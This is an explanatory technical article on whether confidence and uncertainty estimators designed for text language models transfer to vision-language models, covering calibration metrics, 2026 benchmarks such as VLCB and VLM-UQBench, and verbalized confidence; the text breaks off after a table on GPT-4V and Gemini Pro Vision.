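# Do confidence and uncertainty methods built for language models work on vision-language models?

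## What is a confidence estimator, and how is its transfer to images tested?

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. A user can give it a photograph, a medical scan or a stock chart with a question, and it writes an answer. Some of its answers are wrong, but they usually read as fluently as the correct ones. A confidence estimator is any procedure that scores how likely each answer is to be correct. Many papers use the term "uncertainty" for the same score reversed, so high uncertainty means the answer is probably wrong.

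Researchers designed most of these procedures for text-only language models and tested them on those models. The procedures might also work on vision-language models, which share most of their components with language models, but experiments have to establish this. The results depend a good deal on how the experimenter defines and measures successful transfer.

If users know only that a model is right 70% of the time, they can't tell which 30% of its answers to distrust. A confidence score on each answer can help identify them. In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026) list how a system can use this information: it can abstain, defer to a person, trigger a check, or route the question to a stronger model. In a hospital, for example, software might report its confident readings of scans and send the doubtful ones to a radiologist.

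### From picture to answer

A vision-language model has two main parts. The vision encoder is a neural network that cuts the picture into small squares, called patches, and turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). The language backbone is an ordinary language model. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each also represented by a vector. An adapter between the two parts converts the encoder's vectors into the form the backbone expects. These converted vectors, called visual tokens, go before the question's tokens, and the backbone processes them all as one sequence.

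*Grounded or Guessing?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) gives the dimensions of five such models. In one of them, LLaVA-NeXT-13B, the encoder divides each square of 336 by 336 pixels into patches of 14 by 14, which makes 576 patches per square. The backbone is Vicuna-13B, a text model with 40 layers. A typical question in GQA, a widely used dataset of questions about everyday scenes, is about nine words long, so most of the backbone's input comes from the image.

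At each layer, the backbone computes a new vector for every token, called a hidden state or activation. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the sequence, and repeats until the answer is complete. A confidence estimator can therefore use the generated text, the token probabilities, or the hidden states. Text-only models have all three in the same form, so nearly every text method will run on a vision-language model with little or no modification, though this doesn't guarantee that its scores will be good.

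### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence estimator can have good calibration without good discrimination, or the reverse. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match the actual frequency of correct answers, so about 80% of the answers scored 80% should be right. Discrimination is how well the scores rank correct answers above incorrect ones.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

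$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{j=1}^{b}\frac{|B_j|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}(B_j)-\mathrm{acc}(B_j)\bigr|$$

Here *n* is the number of answers, *b* is the number of bins (Khanmohammadi and colleagues use ten of equal width), and *B<sub>j</sub>* is the set of answers in bin *j*. Lower values are better.

The Brier score skips the bins. It is the mean squared distance between the confidence *p<sub>k</sub>* in an answer and the outcome *o<sub>k</sub>*, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not:

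$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}(p_k-o_k)^2$$

Lower values are again better, and the measure depends on both calibration and discrimination. The standard measure of discrimination alone is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly drawn incorrect one, with ties counting half.

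$$\mathrm{AUROC}=P(s^{+}>s^{-})+\tfrac{1}{2}P(s^{+}=s^{-})$$

A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

An invented example shows how much ECE, the Brier score and AUROC can diverge. Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right and four wrong. Estimator A gives a confidence of 0.8 to five answers, of which four are correct, and 0.4 to the other five, of which two are correct. In both bins the confidence equals the fraction of correct answers, so the ECE is 0. For the Brier score, the four correct answers at 0.8 contribute 0.04 each and the wrong one 0.64, while the two correct answers at 0.4 contribute 0.36 each and the three wrong ones 0.16 each. The total is 2.00 and the mean 0.20. For AUROC, there are 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. The correct answer has the higher score in 12 pairs, the same score in 10 and the lower score in 2. Counting each tie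 as half gives (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71.

Estimator B gives 0.99 to the first answer, 0.98 to the second, and so on down to 0.90 for the tenth. Every correct answer ranks above every wrong one, so its AUROC is a perfect 1. But all ten answers fall in the top bin, where the average confidence is 0.945 and only 60% are right, so the ECE is 0.345. The four wrong answers, each given a confidence of at least 0.90, raise the Brier score to 0.34. Estimator C gives every answer 0.6.

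| Estimator | ECE (lower is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: two honest levels, 0.8 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| B: perfect order, all above 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| C: always 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

B is the best choice here, despite having the worst calibration. Given a sample of B's answers known to be right or wrong, one can fit a rising curve that maps its raw scores to how often the answers are correct (0.94 and above to nearly 1, 0.93 and below to nearly 0). This removes the overconfidence, at least for new questions that resemble the sample. No curve can make C's scores separate right answers from wrong ones, because C gives every answer the same score. A rising curve can't improve A's AUROC either, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

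Some raw scores, such as the entropy of a probability distribution, are not probabilities and have no ECE until someone maps them onto a scale from 0 to 1. Seifi and colleagues fit such a map for each model and method on a small calibration sample. They also report the figures for a constant prediction, since a constant like C gets a low ECE without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Khanmohammadi and colleagues instead evaluate the confidence that each method produces as published, so ECEs from the two papers are not comparable.

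### The text methods and their record on text

The methods fall into five families. Verbalized methods ask the model for the percentage chance that its answer is correct, or whether the answer is true or false. Token-level methods use the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens as it generated them. Sampling-based methods generate several answers to the same question and measure how much they disagree. Hidden-state probes are small classifiers trained to predict from the model's activations whether its answer is correct. Perturbation-based methods slightly change the wording of the question, the image, or the hidden states, and measure how easily the answer or its probability changes.

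*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, March 2025) is a large comparison of how these methods perform on text. It implemented 29 methods in one software framework and ran them across eleven tasks, including trivia, multiple-choice exams, school mathematics, translation, summarization and checking individual claims in biographies. For methods that need token probabilities or internal states, it used Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B on the question-answering and generation tasks. For methods that need only the text, it used GPT-4o-mini and instruction-tuned versions of the other two models.

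Their main metric was not AUROC. AUROC needs every answer to be either right or wrong, while a translation or a summary is good to a degree, and the cut-off that turns quality into right or wrong has been, in their view, quite arbitrary in earlier work. They used the prediction rejection ratio. The evaluator discards answers from the most uncertain downwards and tracks the average quality of what remains; the area under that curve then goes on a scale between random discarding and an oracle that always discards the worst answer first:

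$$\mathrm{PRR}=\frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{unc}}-\mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{rnd}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{oracle}}-\mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{rnd}}}$$

A ratio of 1 matches the oracle, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value is worse than chance.

No method was best in every setting. On outputs of one or two characters, the simplest baseline, the probability of the whole answer, reached a ratio of 0.71, compared with 0.64 for a leading sampling-based method that compares the meanings of several answers. On outputs longer than about 210 characters, the baseline fell to 0.26 while the sampling method stayed at 0.63. P(True), which shows the model its own answer and uses the probability it gives to "True" as the score, did no better than random in most cases on the two smaller models. Vashurin and colleagues suspect that models this small cannot recognize gaps in their own knowledge. Among the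 text-only methods, verbalized confidence did clearly worse than sampling on open questions but better on multiple choice.

Even on text, the ranking of confidence estimators varied with answer length, question type and probably model size. Researchers have to hold these constant when comparing text with images before they can attribute a change in ranking to the images.

The LM-Polygraph list does not include probes trained on labels marking answers as right or wrong, or methods that perturb hidden states. It therefore provides no evidence of how well these methods work on text.

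### Three meanings of transfer

"This text method works on vision-language models" can mean at least three things, which call for different experiments.

The weakest claim is that the recipe transfers, meaning that an experimenter can repeat the published procedure on the new model. For a prompt, this means sending the same prompt along with the image. For a probe, it means collecting hidden states and correctness labels from the vision-language model and training new weights. The procedure may need a small change. SAPLMA, a probe from 2023, originally took its hidden state from the text of the answer alone, which is enough for a self-contained statement like "the capital of the US is DC". But a vision-language model often answers "red", and nobody can tell whether that is correct without the question and the picture. Khanmohammadi and colleagues therefore extract the hidden state after the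 image, the question and the answer together.

A stronger claim is that a trained estimator transfers, meaning that a probe trained on text questions also works on image questions without any change to its weights. For many pairs of models this test is impossible, because a probe takes a hidden state of fixed length, and that length varies between models, from 2,560 numbers in DeepSeek-VL2 to 5,376 in Gemma-3-27B. But vision-language models are often built on a text model. InternVL3.5-14B, for example, is built on Qwen3-14B, so a probe trained on the text model's answers would at least have the right input size. Successful transfer would remove the need to label image questions, and it would be evidence that the model represents its chance of being wrong in much the same way with or without an image.

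The third claim is that the ranking of methods transfers, so the best method on text is also the best on images. This matters most to a practitioner who has text benchmarks but no labelled images. The ranking can change completely even if every recipe transfers tolerably well.

The two main side-by-side tests of 2026 examine the recipe, and neither applies a text-trained estimator to images. Khanmohammadi and colleagues come closest because they train probes on one dataset and test them on others, but their training questions also have pictures, so the datasets differ in subject matter and question format instead. They test the ranking of methods only indirectly. Their image results can be compared with the text results of Vashurin and colleagues, but the models, tasks and metrics all differ, and any of these differences could change the ranking.

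### The two tests side by side

Khanmohammadi and colleagues released the older of the two tests, a benchmark called VLCB, in May 2026. Seifi and colleagues released the other in September.

| | VLCB, by Khanmohammadi and colleagues | Seifi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five open-weight models from five families, 4.5B (active) to 27B parameters | Twelve open-weight models from the InternVL and Qwen-VL series, 2B to 72B parameters |
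| Methods | Seven earlier methods and the team's own probe | Training-free methods only: verbalized, token-level, sampling-based |
| Training data | 20,000 GQA items, plus 5,000 for validation | None, apart from a small calibration sample |
| Test data | 30,514 items from seven sources | Five benchmarks in six sets, 60 to 2,017 items each |
| Longest answer | 64 new tokens | 170 new tokens |
| Judge of correctness | gpt-5-mini, which also sees the image | GPT-4o, from question, reference and answer |
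| Headline average | All items pooled, then averaged over models | Equal weight for every benchmark set |

VLCB is designed to test generalization. Every probe trains only on GQA, where most answers are a single word. The test items come from a held-out part of GQA (12,568 items); POPE, which asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture (9,000); medical images (4,549); college-level problems in four-option and ten-option versions (1,720 and 1,725); financial charts (892); and open-ended dialogue about images (60). The team checked that no image-question pair appears in both the training and test data. Because all models are told to answer briefly and only the 60 dialogue items are open-ended, the benchmark provides little evidence about long answers.

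The seven earlier methods are P(True), a request for a percentage (Self-Probing), an average over the original question and ten rewordings (Prompt Ensembles), the probes P(I Know), SAPLMA and InternalInspector, and CCPS, which perturbs hidden states. The eighth, BICR, is the paper's own method. BICR and P(I Know) each received a search over 50 configurations for every model and random seed. SAPLMA, InternalInspector and CCPS kept their published settings, which their designers had chosen for text-only models, so a low score for one of these three may come from those settings as well as from the image. This does not appear to be a deliberate attempt to favor BICR, since keeping published settings is common and CCPS is an earlier method by the same first author.

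Seifi and colleagues group their test questions by answer length. For short answers, they use ScienceQA (2,017 multiple-choice items), MMMU (825, also multiple-choice) and MM-Vet (218 questions with concise free answers). For sentence-length answers, they use 200 items from FSVQA. For long answers, they use the 60 questions of LLaVA-Bench and repeat the MM-Vet questions with an instruction to answer in detail. The two versions of MM-Vet have identical images and questions, so if a method does well on one and badly on the other, the form of the answer must be the cause. The twelve models include two generations of each series and three sizes of each generation, so the effect of size can also be separated from that of model family.

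Their AUROC measures how well uncertainty separates wrong answers from correct ones, which gives the same number as using confidence to identify correct answers. Their second metric, coverage at a risk budget, is the largest share of questions a system can answer while keeping its error rate on them under a set limit.

The two studies share only two methods, P(True) and a stated percentage, and word them differently. VLCB includes no method that samples several answers to the same prompt, and Seifi and colleagues exclude every method that needs training, including all probes. Neither study therefore compares semantic entropy, a leading sampling method, with a hidden-state probe on the same images.

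### Pooled and averaged scores

For each model, VLCB's headline AUROC (last row of the table) pools all 30,514 test items. GQA and POPE make up about 71% of these items, so they largely determine the result. Pooling also means that many of the pairs AUROC compares consist of a correct answer from one dataset and a wrong answer from another. An estimator can rank such a pair correctly just by telling an easy dataset from a hard one.

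Qwen3-VL-8B answers 88.7% of POPE questions correctly and 37.2% of the ten-option college problems. An estimator that only recognized which dataset a question came from, and returned the model's accuracy on that dataset, would give every question in a dataset the same score. Its AUROC within any one dataset would therefore be 0.5, which is chance level. On the pooled test set, its AUROC would be about 0.70, as estimated from the counts in the paper.

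No method in VLCB is quite like that, since the probes are trained only on GQA and have no record of accuracy on the other datasets. But a yes-or-no question about a spoon looks different from a ten-option question about plant disease, and an estimator could pick up the difference in difficulty without learning anything about individual answers. That is useful for some purposes, since a deployed system receives a mixture of easy and hard questions, but it is a different skill from spotting the wrong answers among questions of one kind. Khanmohammadi and colleagues recognize that the large datasets dominate, and also report averages that weight each dataset equally.

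Equal weighting, which Seifi and colleagues use throughout, removes both effects but adds noise. The 60 questions of LLaVA-Bench count as much as the 2,017 of ScienceQA, and they make up half of the long-answer score. Averaging over twelve models and three random seeds reduces some of the noise, but not the noise that comes from having few distinct images and questions. An AUROC of 0.75 in both papers does not mean the estimators are equally good, and differences of a few hundredths between the papers are not meaningful.

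### What neither test can settle

Neither study tests a method on text and images under matched conditions. Seifi and colleagues acknowledge this gap and leave it to future work. A matched test might give a picture to a model such as InternVL3.5-14B and a written description with the same information to its text backbone, keeping the questions, answer format and judge the same. Without a test like this, a low AUROC on images shows that a method is weak there, but not whether the image is the cause or the method would be just as weak on text questions of the same difficulty.

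Both studies also test only open-weight models. This is unavoidable for probes and hidden-state perturbation, which need a model's activations, because companies that serve a model through an interface do not provide them. Verbalized confidence and some sampling methods do not need activations, but the studies chose to restrict them to open-weight models too, so that all methods would be tested on the same models. Neither study tests how these methods behave on the largest commercial systems.

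Finally, a language model judges which answers count as correct. To check its judgments, Khanmohammadi and colleagues had one of their team label 350 answers, 50 from each source, without seeing the model's decisions. The annotator could give a clear verdict on 348, and the model agreed on 342 of these (98.3%). It was too strict in three of the six disagreements and too lenient in the other three. All six involved ten-option college problems, financial charts or open dialogue. The result is reassuring for multiple-choice and short answers, but it rests on a single annotator who was not a specialist in grading medical or financial images.

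Long answers are harder to label. The judge used by Seifi and colleagues returns one yes or no for a whole response, so a single false claim can get an otherwise correct paragraph marked wrong, and an omission counts the same as an invention. Random labelling errors pull every method's AUROC towards 0.5 but leave the ranking mostly intact. Systematic errors would do more damage. For instance, a judge that tended to accept confident-sounding answers would inflate the AUROC of estimators that respond to the same tone.

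## What does an image change for a confidence estimator?

An image changes the task of a confidence estimator in four ways. The model can ignore the image and answer from the wording of the question. A blurred image, or a question that doesn't fit the image, can make an answer unreliable. A model that misreads the image may repeat the mistake every time it answers. And nobody can judge a short answer such as "red" without seeing the image.

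The evidence for these changes is uneven. Researchers have measured how bad photographs and questions that don't fit the image affect confidence scores in nine models. They have also shown that some answers hardly depend on the image, but have mostly not related this to confidence scores. Only one experiment, on one model, supports the claim about repeated misreadings. The point about short answers is an inference from how the methods work.

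### Answers from the language prior

A vision-language model can answer "yellow" to "What color is the banana?" without using the image, because text about bananas nearly always describes them as yellow. The model's language prior is what it would answer from the wording alone. An answer's visual grounding is how much it depends on the image. Ungrounded answers are often correct, which makes them hard to notice.

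A confidence score can be accurate even when the answer isn't grounded in the image, because the score estimates only whether the answer is correct. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model is shown 100 photographs of bananas, 90 yellow and 10 green, ignores them all, and answers "yellow" with a probability of 0.9 each time. It is right 90 times, so its calibration is perfect. But every answer gets the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the scores can't separate the ten mistakes from the correct answers. If half the bananas were green, the same scores would be 40 points too high, because confidence that comes from the model's prior is reliable only to the extent that the images are typical.

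Khanmohammadi and colleagues cite three papers from 2025 as evidence that models behave like this. By their account, Yang and colleagues found that certain attention heads, the components that control how much each token draws on the others, attend up to five times more strongly to text than to visual tokens. They credit Woo and colleagues and Fu and colleagues with finding that a model's answer probabilities are nearly the same with the real image and a blank one. The blank-image result is stronger evidence because it concerns the output. Attention weights show where a head takes its information from, but not how much that information affects the answer, and "up to five times" describes the most extreme heads.

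Another approach is to keep the image but change what it shows. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) tests models on classic visual illusions edited to reverse the correct answer. Many models gave the same answer as before. They may have been recalling what they had learned about a famous illusion, which the paper lists as one cause, along with low image resolution and entangled visual features. A model that can't detect the edit will also repeat its answer. Famous illusions are probably close to a worst case for recall, since models will have been trained on so much text about them.

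A user also cannot rely on the model's own account of what it saw. *A Heart Means Recursion* (2026) cites one study in which models described images that were absent and another in which they wrote that they were re-examining an image but did not do so.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues go too far when they argue that existing estimators can't detect ungrounded answers. Their reason is that a hidden-state probe, for example, reads the model's state only once and can't compare it with the state the model would have without the image. But their own method, BICR, also reads one hidden state from one ordinary pass at test time, and uses blacked-out images only during training. If BICR detects grounding, that one state must contain the information, and an ordinary probe lacks the training to use it.

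It is hard to establish whether BICR picks up grounding, because nobody has a direct measure of grounding. Khanmohammadi and colleagues treat an answer as more grounded the more the hidden state changes when a black image replaces the real one. They describe this change as necessary but not sufficient for grounding. The state might change only because the image went dark, even though the answer came from the prior.

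### Bad photographs, unclear questions and mismatches

A text-only model can be uncertain because it lacks the knowledge to answer or because the question is vague. A vision-language model can also be uncertain because the photograph is too dark to read or doesn't show what the question is about. Depending on the cause, the right response may be to take another photograph, reword the question, or ask somebody else, but a single confidence score doesn't indicate which.

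Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-UQBench*, built a benchmark that separates these sources. They published it in February 2026 and revised it heavily in October. Its core is 600 items from VizWiz, a collection of photographs that blind people took with a phone and asked questions about. For each item, five crowd workers had marked the reasons why people might disagree about the answer. Wang and colleagues turned these votes into rules:

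| Subset | Votes required, out of five | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | At most one for poor image quality, and at most two for any problem with the question | 150 |
| Image | At least four for poor image quality, and at most two for any problem with the question | 150 |
| Text | At least three for an invalid or subjective question, and at most one for poor image quality | 150 |
| Cross-modal | All five for an ambiguous question, or all five for an answer that isn't in the image | 150 (122 unique) |

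Three annotators then removed unclear cases by hand. According to the October revision, 28 rows of the Cross-modal subset are duplicates, which leaves 572 unique items.

This benchmark uses AUROC in an unusual way, to measure the chance that an item from a problem subset gets a higher uncertainty score than a Clean item, whether or not the model answered either one correctly. A high value means that a method detects bad inputs, but not necessarily wrong answers, since a model can be right about a blurred photograph and wrong about a sharp one.

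Wang and colleagues tested nine methods designed for text, including several token-level scores, P(True), and sampling-based scores such as semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. In the February version, which covered four models, they concluded that different methods work best for different sources of uncertainty. Semantic entropy was best at flagging unclear questions on three of the four models, while each model had a different best method for poor images. They also described poor images as consistently the hardest source, citing, for example, an average AUROC of 0.55 on LLaVA. In their table, however, the nine methods average 0.59 on LLaVA for poor images, and 0.55 is the average for mismatches.

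The October revision, which tests nine mostly newer models, reaches a different conclusion. The table gives its AUROC for semantic entropy on each source. The last column uses only the number of words in the answer, not an uncertainty method.

| Model | Image | Text | Cross-modal | Image, from answer length alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.80 | not available |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
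| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Mismatches between image and question are now the hardest source to detect on eight of the nine models, although on two of the Gemini models the difference from poor images is only about 0.01, and each figure has a margin of error of 0.04 to 0.07. Unclear questions, the one source that text-only models also face, are the easiest to detect or tie for easiest on every model.

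The methods show much less sign of specialization. Semantic entropy is the best of the nine in 15 of the 18 combinations of an open model and a source. On the Gemini models, which expose only four of the scores, a simple measure of word overlap between the samples is usually best. P(True) does worse than chance in several settings. On Gemma 4 12B, its AUROC is 0.29 for poor images and 0.26 for unclear questions, so the model was usually more confident on the bad inputs than on the clean ones.

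The last column is a reason to treat all of these results with caution. Across the eight models with stored answers and the three sources, answer length alone beats semantic entropy in 7 of 24 comparisons. A plausible reason is that a model given an unreadable photograph tends to explain the problem instead of naming an object, which changes the form of its answer. An estimator could then detect bad photographs without measuring the model's uncertainty. The Cross-modal and Clean items also differ in more than their source. For 84% of the Cross-modal items but none of the Clean ones, at least three crowd workers expected people to give synonymous answers. Wang and colleagues examine this difference separately.

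### Damaging one input at a time

Such confounds are always possible when comparing different items, so Wang and colleagues also damage clean ones. They use 150 Clean VizWiz items, 150 from the general dataset VQAv2, and 600 from CLEVR, a dataset of questions about computer-generated scenes of simple objects. Seven kinds of edit change the image, including blur, noise, darkening and blacked-out pixels. Five change the question: typos, dropped words, shuffled phrases, and two rewrites by GPT-4o that make the question invalid or subjective. Three change how well the question and image fit together. One rewords the question so that it could refer to several objects, another changes it to be about something the image doesn't show, and the third blacks out the part of the image that the question is about.

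Each damaged item has its own clean original, so the measure can be simple. The uncertainty-rise rate is the share of the *n* pairs in which the uncertainty score *U* goes up:

$$\mathrm{URR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\bigl[U_i^{\mathrm{damaged}}>U_i^{\mathrm{clean}}\bigr]$$

Sampling is random, so a score will rise about half the time even if nothing has changed. Wang and colleagues therefore compare how often a score rises after an edit with how often it rises when the same clean item is sampled twice. They tested three sampling-based scores on four models, counting the combinations of model, dataset and edit in which the rate exceeded this reference. It did so in 112 of 168 combinations for image edits, about 61 of 120 for question edits, and 10 to 14 of 40 for edits to the fit between image and question. Sampling-based methods often react to a degraded picture but seldom to a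 question that no longer matches it. This may be partly because the edits to the fit are deliberately small, and no person checked how much ambiguity each one created.

A rise in uncertainty is most useful when the damage has made the answer wrong. To test whether uncertainty rises in these cases, the team correlated the change in score with whether a correct answer became incorrect, using CLEVR, where the correct answers are known exactly. The correlation was weak in both versions and varied between models.

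The exact error rates in the February version are less reliable. The revision reports faults in 138 of the 600 CLEVR labels and replaces a scorer that searched for the reference answer as a string of characters. On clean counting questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B would have scored 12.7% with the old scorer, compared with 98.7% with the new one. Because an edit can only turn an answer from right to wrong if it was right to begin with, the old scorer would have capped the error rate at 12.7%. Four different edits in the February table have exactly that rate for counting on the Qwen model, so the old scorer very likely hid most of the counting errors.

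### The same mistake ten times

Sampling-based methods introduce randomness when the model picks each token of its answer. The visual tokens are fixed by then, so they are identical in every run.

Take an invented case in which the photograph shows a green banana and the model answers "yellow". Ten samples all come back "yellow". Semantic entropy depends on the share *p(c)* of samples in each group of meanings *c*:

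$$H=-\sum_{c}p(c)\log p(c)$$

The only group has a share of 1, so the entropy is 0, the lowest possible value. If the samples had split into six "yellow" and four "green", the entropy would have been about 0.67 (with natural logarithms), which might have flagged the answer as uncertain. A model can also give ten identical answers without being completely certain. If it gives "yellow" a probability of 0.97, all ten samples will be "yellow" about 74% of the time. More samples would give a better estimate of that probability, but they couldn't show that yellow is the wrong color.

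A text-only model can repeat a misconception in the same way, so the problem isn't unique to images, but an image adds another stage where an error can enter before sampling begins. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (2025) cites research suggesting that perceptual failures can also originate in the language decoder, even when the encoder has represented the image adequately. The visual tokens might contain the green and the language prior might override it, in which case the ten answers would look the same.

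Huy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested part of this argument in *Visual Semantic Entropy*. From the deliberately misleading images in the VILP dataset, they kept only those that the model answered incorrectly, so a good uncertainty score should have been high on all of them. To estimate how definite the model's reading of each image was, they converted the final hidden state of each visual token into probabilities over the vocabulary, as if the model were about to write a word there, and averaged the entropy of these distributions over the image. They counted an image as visually confident if its average was low.

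Semantic entropy was high on the visually uncertain images and low on the visually confident ones, although the model was wrong about both. Slightly altering the image between samples, which is the basis of the paper's own method, raised entropy on the confident images as well.

The argument predicts this pattern, but Huy and colleagues show it only for Qwen2.5-VL on one dataset of unusual images. Their measure is also a proxy. The model writes its answer after the visual tokens and never has to write a word at their positions, so the probabilities there may not reflect how it interprets the image. How much confident misreadings matter in practice depends on how common they are among ordinary errors, which the experiment doesn't establish.

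Ordinary image degradation does affect the sampled answers. In *Unveiling Uncertainty*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) added increasing amounts of random noise to pictures of living things and asked about each species' habits. Semantic entropy was generally higher for noisier images and fell as they added sentences describing the species. Together with Wang and colleagues' results on poor photographs, these findings suggest that sampling can detect when a model has trouble interpreting an image. Sampling fails when the model misinterprets an image without difficulty.

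### Short answers without a picture

SAPLMA and some other text methods have trouble with a short answer like "red". For a text-only model, adding the question restores the missing context. That isn't enough for a question about an image, because the same text, "What color is the car?" followed by "red", can be correct for one photograph and wrong for another.

Adding an image therefore limits any component that reads only text. A second language model acting as a fact-checker could assess the name of a capital city from its own knowledge, but it can only guess about the car. SAPLMA was fairly easy to repair because it reads hidden states, which can contain information from the picture. An external text-only checker doesn't read those states, so it either needs a description of the picture, which may be wrong, or must be replaced with a checker that accepts images.

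No experiment here compares the same method with and without this repair, so the size of the effect is unknown. The effect also depends on how models are told to answer. VLCB's instructions call for brief answers, but models don't always give them without being told to. Wang and colleagues scored only the first 20 tokens of each answer, and for five of their open models, between 84% and 97% of the answers to VizWiz questions were longer than that. A longer answer such as "the car on the left is red" gives a text method more to work with, but confirming it still requires the photograph.

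### Does training on images alter calibration?

A language model needs further training before it can use images, and this training often changes the backbone's weights. If the training makes the model's probabilities match its accuracy less closely, a confidence method built for text could fail on a vision-language model even when a question has no image.

Chen and colleagues tested this by giving text-only multiple-choice questions to four vision-language models and to the language models they came from. Confidence was the probability of the chosen option. These are the results on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions:

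| Language model → vision-language model | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B → LLaVA-7B | 0.375 → 0.421 | 0.589 → 0.640 | 0.213 → 0.224 |
| Vicuna-13B → LLaVA-13B | 0.414 → 0.431 | 0.667 → 0.739 | 0.253 → 0.308 |
| LLaMA2-13B-Chat → LLaVA-LLaMA2 | 0.400 → 0.407 | 0.667 → 0.636 | 0.267 → 0.229 |
| Qwen-7B → Qwen-VL-Chat | 0.424 → 0.500 | 0.550 → 0.599 | 0.134 → 0.099 |

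Calibration got worse in two pairs and better in the other two, and results on four other text datasets were also mixed. The Qwen pair is the least informative because it compares a base model with a chat model, and training on conversation may explain some of the difference. In every row, the ECE almost equals the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so the models were overconfident at nearly every level of confidence. Most of that overconfidence was already in the language model.

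Chen and colleagues also compared calibration on image questions before and after visual fine-tuning. The first stage of LLaVA's training trains only the adapter between the vision encoder and the backbone, and the second trains the backbone too. After the second stage, LLaVA-13B's ECE fell from 0.235 to 0.101 on one image benchmark, MMBench, but rose from 0.101 to 0.139 on another, SEED-Bench. The team concludes that calibration does not change consistently.

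That is correct for the ECE, but the ECE doesn't measure the direction of the error. On MMBench, LLaVA-13B went from underconfident after the first stage (average confidence 0.42, accuracy 0.64) to overconfident after the second (average confidence 0.84, accuracy 0.74). The same reversal occurs on SEED-Bench and on the two other image datasets with complete figures, BilbaoQA2 and RealworldQA. A correction fitted to the earlier model would have needed refitting.

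So if text methods fail on images, visual training doesn't seem to explain much of the failure, at least in these models. The models are several generations older than those in the 2026 benchmarks, all the questions are multiple-choice, and ECE doesn't measure whether the scores rank right answers above wrong ones.

The same paper comes close to a matched test of images against text. Chen and colleagues replaced the images in a set of questions with accurate descriptions written by GPT-4V, and gave both versions to LLaVA. The model was much more confident with the descriptions than with the images after its first stage of training, but only slightly more confident after the second. Chen and colleagues report the average confidence in each case, but not whether confidence was better at identifying errors when the model was given descriptions instead of images.

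## Can a vision-language model say how sure it is?

Asking a model how confident it is takes little compute and works the same way with or without an image, but the results so far are mixed. When models write their confidence as a percentage, they mostly write 100%, so the figures do little to identify wrong answers. P(True) instead uses a probability from inside the model. It ranks answers fairly well in one of the two main studies and barely better than chance in the other, even on the same model. Models allowed to answer "unknown" seldom do.

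### Three ways of asking

To get a written percentage, Seifi and colleagues instruct the model, in a sentence added to the question, to rate its confidence between 0 and 100% and return the answer and the number in a fixed format. A program then extracts the number, or records the lowest possible confidence if it can't find one. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested a two-step version, Self-Probing, in VLCB. The model answers first, then estimates in a second query how likely the answer is to be correct.

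P(True) also takes a second query. In Seifi and colleagues' version, the prompt repeats the question, gives the model's own answer as a "possible answer", and asks whether it is (A) True or (B) False. The program looks at the probabilities at the point where the model is about to commit to an option. A model can express the same choice as "A", "(A" or "True", so the program adds up the probabilities of all these forms, does the same for "False", and divides:

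$$P(\mathrm{True})=\frac{m_{\mathrm{True}}}{m_{\mathrm{True}}+m_{\mathrm{False}}}$$

Here *m* is the total probability of all the forms of an option. If *m* is 0.50 for "True" and 0.30 for "False", with the remaining 0.20 on unrelated tokens, the score is 0.50/0.80, or about 0.63.

For abstention, the model is instructed to return "unknown" if it can't answer confidently. The result is a yes-or-no flag, so it can't be used to rank the answers the model does give.

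| Method | What the program reads | Access needed | Passes through the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written percentage | A number in the reply | Text only | 1 |
| Self-Probing | A number in a second reply | Text only | 2 |
| P(True) | Probabilities of "True" and "False" | Token probabilities | 2 |
| Abstention | Whether the reply contains "unknown" | Text only | 1 |

### Most written percentages are 100%

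In December 2023, Groot and Valdenegro-Toro (*Overconfidence is Key*, 2024) asked two commercial models, GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision, to state their confidence as a percentage. The researchers used 39 private photographs from Japan, which the models could not have seen in training, and chose hard questions, such as how many lanterns are floating on a river or where a picture was taken.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
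|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 51.2% | 62.6% | 0.113 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 50.0% | 88.4% | 0.384 |

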